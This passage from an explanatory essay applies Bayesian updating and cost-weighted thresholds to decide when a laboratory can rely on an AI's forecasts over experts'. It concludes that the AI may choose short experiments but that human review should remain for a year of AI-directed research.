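The experts still have almost as much work, because half the questions are easy and they must forecast those too to find the disagreements. Screening out easy questions first would roughly halve the number of forecasts. The correlation within groups may also rise, since disagreements within a group are often in the same direction. Spreading the answers over many experts would keep the choice of experts from adding much error.

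If the experiments produce numerical results, and the errors and noise are as assumed earlier (s = 0.5), the laboratory could screen out predictable experiments and run only about 290 of the rest, for about $37,000. This is the cheapest version if the laboratory cares about forecasts of that kind.

### What the 5% standard assumes

A significance test gives the same result whether the laboratory is choosing tomorrow's experiment or handing over its whole research programme. A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the record, and uses the record to update it. The laboratory can then base its decision on the updated probability and on how much harm a mistake would do.

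In its post on comparing two forecasters, Metaculus says that winning a contest is some evidence of being better, though not much. Suppose one forecaster has a typical error of 0.15 and the other 0.20, and nobody knows which is which. The better one wins a 100-question contest 76% of the time, so the winner has a 76% chance of being the better one. If wrongly choosing either forecaster would be equally bad, someone who has to choose should pick the winner, even if the lead isn't statistically significant.

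Usually the mistakes aren't equally costly. Suppose relying on the AI gains B if it is better than the experts and loses C if it isn't. Relying on it is then worthwhile if the probability that it is better exceeds

C / (B + C)

For someone with no prior opinion, a lead that just reaches two-sided 5% significance means roughly a 97.5% probability that the AI is better. Requiring that level of confidence makes sense if wrongly trusting the AI does 39 times as much harm as rightly trusting it does good. This standard may be reasonable for a research programme, but it is far too strict for choosing which of two short experiments to run first.

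### One record and two decisions

Suppose a laboratory resolves 100 independent questions on which the AI's forecast was about 65% and the experts' was about 35%, or the reverse. The AI's forecast is closer to the outcome on 58 of them. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so 58% is 1.6 standard errors above 50%, which isn't statistically significant.

Before seeing the record, the laboratory thought the AI's true share of such questions was probably near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The prior and the record are equally precise, so the updated estimate is halfway between them, at 54%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This gives an 87% probability that the true share is above 50%, meaning that the AI is better on these questions.

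That probability depends less on the prior as the record grows. The table assumes that each prior has the same standard deviation and that the AI's share stays at 58%.

| Prior estimate of the AI's share | Before the record | After 100 questions | After 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 66% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 87% | over 99% |
| 55% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |

The laboratory is considering letting the AI choose which short experiments to run first when it disagrees with the experts. Each batch would save a week of computing if the AI is better and waste two weeks if it isn't, so the change is worthwhile only if the probability that the AI is better exceeds 2/3, or about 67%. That probability is 87%, so the laboratory should go ahead, and it can expect to save about 0.6 weeks per batch. Waiting for a significant result could take hundreds more questions, and the laboratory would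 give up that saving on every batch in the meantime. A colleague whose prior estimate was 45% would arrive at 66% and narrowly disagree.

The laboratory is also considering letting the AI direct its research for a year without human review. It estimates that this would gain 20 weeks of progress if the AI is better and lose 400 if it isn't, because a bad direction could go unnoticed and others might build on it. The plan is worthwhile only if the probability that the AI is better exceeds 400/420, or about 95%. At 87%, the expected loss is more than 30 weeks, so the laboratory should keep human review.

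If the AI kept winning 58% of the disagreements, about 170 questions in all would raise the probability that it is better on questions like those in the record from 87% to 95%. But a year of research also involves choosing problems and interpreting results that nobody can check quickly. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's advantage carries over to such work, and that otherwise the AI is equally likely to be better or worse. With the current record, the probability that it is better at directing the research is then 0.7 × 87% + 0.3 × 50%, or 76%.

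Even an unlimited record would raise that figure only to 85%. To pass the 95% threshold, the laboratory would have to be at least 90% sure that the advantage carries over, and it can't learn that from more questions of the same kind. It could instead reduce the possible loss from a mistake. If experts reviewed the AI's direction every month and that cut the loss from 400 weeks to 40, with the same gain, the threshold would fall to 67%, and the existing record would be enough.
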